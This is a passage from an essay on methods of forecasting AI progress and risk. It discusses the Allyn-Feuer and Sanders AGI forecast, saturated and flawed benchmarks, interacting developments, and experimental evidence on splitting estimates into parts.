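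Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves warn that showing a technology won't arrive requires ruling out every possible version of it, including those nobody has imagined. They cite a 1920 *New York Times* editorial that declared spaceflight impossible because a rocket in a vacuum has nothing to push against. Its writer had not considered that a rocket pushes against its own exhaust.

Their forecast also leaves out a route that mattered to Open Philanthropy, which had asked the question and said its real interest was the threat AI might pose to human existence. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders divide such threats into those in which AI does ordinary work on a huge scale and those in which a superintelligence does one exceptional thing, such as designing a lethal virus. They note that the price of labour is irrelevant to the second kind, because the AI would have to do it only once. Mass-produced robots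 and a great expansion of chip production might not be needed either. They forecast only the first kind, which was a fair reading of the contest's definition, so their 0.4 per cent does not cover the whole danger.

An obvious remedy is to add a line for "some other route", though nobody has much evidence about what probability to give it. Adding routes freely makes the total too high, a problem named in the title of an Effective Altruism Forum post, *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*. Ten independent routes at 10 per cent each give a 65 per cent chance of at least one. If the right figure for each was 5 per cent, the total should have been 40 per cent, and lower still if the routes depended on the same breakthrough.

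### Benchmarks that saturate or break

Precise targets become obsolete in a way that "AGI" doesn't. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. A forecaster who had asked when AI would pass 90 per cent got a clear answer, but she can't use the same test to measure further progress.

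The two scores also come from different sets of problems. The launch version had 50. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43, after finding errors that affected 42 per cent of problems across all the FrontierMath tiers. The corrections could not plausibly explain a rise from 5 to nearly 98 per cent, but they matter for forecasts that a score will reach a given threshold. If the answer key is wrong for one problem in ten, a model that answers every problem correctly scores only 90 per cent, and a forecast of 95 per cent cannot come true.

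In 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for two coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, on which models repair faults in real software. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Faulty tests lower scores and leaked problems raise them, so a forecaster could hardly tell whether a given score was too high or too low.

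These cases are not unusual. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and that researchers have documented questions from widely used tests leaking into training data. In 2020, a small panel of experts consulted by Gruetzemacher and colleagues already named the quality of performance measures among the top priorities for research on AI forecasting.

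Sarma and colleagues recommend tests with new questions every month, tests that a program generates on the spot, and secret problem sets with tightly controlled access. All three make cheating harder, but models can still reach the top of the scale. A question that will stay open for years therefore needs a rule for replacing its test. The agency worried about hospital software could forecast the chance that a model exploits newly discovered flaws within a day, name today's best test of that ability, and appoint a panel to choose another if the test fails. Relying on a panel brings back some human judgement, and with it some of the vagueness that the benchmark was meant to remove.

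### When two developments combine

Separate forecasts can all be accurate and still miss the combined effect of two developments. Suppose 1,000 organisations let AI agents handle their payments, and attackers break into ten of them each year, or 1 per cent. A security specialist forecasts that AI will make attacks so cheap that the share rises to 10 per cent. An economist forecasts that the number of organisations using such agents will rise to 3,000. The first change alone would mean 100 break-ins a year and the second alone 30, but both together would mean 300.

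| | 1,000 organisations | 3,000 organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers break into 1% | 10 | 30 |
| Attackers break into 10% | 100 | 300 |

The specialist, who assumes that adoption stays the same, expects 90 more break-ins. The economist, if she considers crime at all, expects 20 more. Adding both increases to the original ten gives 120, but if both forecasts are right, there will be 300.

The developments can also slow each other. Organisations that read about stolen payments may disconnect their agents. The economist's forecast would then be too high because she left out the attacks. Fast adoption of AI tools for repairing software could likewise make the specialist's forecast too high.

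Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to answer more conditional questions, such as how AI's progress would change under different investment or diplomatic choices. Similarly, the specialist could estimate break-ins once for slow adoption and once for fast adoption, and the economist could do the same for cheap and expensive attacks. Forecasters can't cover every pair of components this way, since five components make 10 pairs and twenty make 190. They have to choose the pairs with a clear mechanism between them, and may choose badly.

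Allyn-Feuer and Sanders deserve some credit for raising their estimates of the risks of war and regulation because they expected people to react to AGI. A set of forecasts from separate specialists could easily leave out this interaction.

### What experiments on splitting found

Researchers have tested whether people estimate better when they divide a problem into parts. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 students at the University of Pennsylvania questions with known answers, such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans had used in 1970. Half of the students answered directly. The others estimated the population, the size of the average family, the share of families with cameras, the share of those families with Polaroids, the packs each owner used and the share of film that was colour, and the researchers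 calculated an answer from these estimates.

Error is the larger of the estimate and the true answer divided by the smaller, so 1 means the estimate was exactly right and 10 means it was off by a factor of ten. The students took part in three groups, and not every group got every question.

| Question | Median error, direct | Median error, split |
|---|---|---|
| Families in the United States | 1.3 to 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.3 |
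| High-school dropouts | 5.3 to 5.9 | 2.2 to 6.0 |
| Packs of Polaroid film | 5.1 to 21.1 | 2.1 to 7.0 |
| Pounds of tobacco | 9.0 to 103.2 | 2.1 to 7.4 |
| Postcards sent in to a radio contest | 351 to 831 | 148 to 185 |

Splitting a question into parts did worse than asking it directly in only one of 13 comparisons, and it helped most on the questions students knew least about. But the benefit varied widely. On the tobacco question, splitting cut the median error from 103 to 2 in one group and only from 9 to 6 in another.

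MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) found in *Judgmental Decomposition* that splitting a problem into parts can make estimates less accurate. They recruited 280 people through a University of Oregon newspaper and randomly assigned them to direct or split versions of ten problems. Six had answers in the millions or billions, and four had answers of about 4,000 or less.

| Problem | Average error, direct | Average error, split |
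|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area of the United States | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin | 1.8 | 1.4 |
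| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Splitting a question into parts improved the estimates for five of the six large numbers, though only the gains on accidents, wheat and area were too large to be explained by chance. It worsened the estimates for three of the four small numbers, and those for immigration became almost ten times worse. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain on large numbers as roughly 20-fold, but they got this by subtracting one error from the other. Dividing them gives a smaller but still substantial improvement, typically three- or fourfold.

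Disaggregation failed on the immigration problem because people found its parts as hard to estimate as the whole. Their errors also did not cancel out. If two parts are each 20 per cent too high, the product is 44 per cent too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). If one is 20 per cent too high and the other 20 per cent too low, the product is only 4 per cent too low.

Splitting problems made people slightly less overconfident. When people answered directly, they expected 39 per cent of their estimates to be within 10 per cent of the true value, but only 11 per cent were. When problems were split, people expected 33 per cent to be that close, and 9 per cent were.

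MacGregor (2001), in *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, advises people to split a problem only when they can estimate the parts more accurately or confidently than the whole. He also suggests splitting the same problem in more than one way. Green, Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Forecasting Principles*, report that his review covered 15 tests from three studies and found that splitting problems reduced error by 42 per cent when uncertainty was high.

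### From almanac questions to future dates

These experiments mostly concerned facts found in an almanac, so they are most relevant to the large quantities inside an AI forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had to consider whether AGI would need about 100,000 silicon wafers or a billion. Splitting that estimate should help because the number is huge and very uncertain, and an engineer can look up some of its parts, such as the output of a present-day factory.

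Disaggregation can also help with trends. Green and colleagues suggest forecasting road deaths by multiplying the distance people drive, which is rising, by deaths per mile, which are falling. A forecaster could similarly estimate AI spending by multiplying the number of tasks by a falling price per task.

The experiments provide much less evidence about estimating the probability that researchers will invent an algorithm by 2043. People estimating American film sales had some idea of the population, but nobody knows as much about an undiscovered algorithm. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders introduce their estimates for algorithms and fast learning with "Hard to say", so those parts may fail MacGregor's test. The estimate of chip costs is more likely to pass, since Sanders has a doctorate in semiconductor physics.

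Errors in probabilities may also be less likely to cancel. If caution leads a forecaster to put each of ten steps a tenth too low, say 63 per cent instead of 70, the product of her ten estimates will be only about a third of what it should be. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* analyses how random errors in the parts affect the combined probability, but this concerns how consistent the estimates are, not whether they are consistently too low.

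Forecasting a date is even less like estimating a figure listed in an almanac, because the answer doesn't exist yet and governments or companies may change it by reacting to the forecast. A forecaster also can't run MacGregor and Armstrong's comparison until the event has happened, which is another reason to prefer parts that resolve within a year or two.

A forecaster can estimate a probability both directly and by multiplying the probabilities of separate steps, then see how far apart the two estimates are. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did this informally, and were surprised that multiplication gave a much lower figure than their intuition. A gap that large means at least one of the estimates is badly wrong, and averaging them would hide the problem. It is better for the forecaster to go back through the steps and find the one she doesn't believe.
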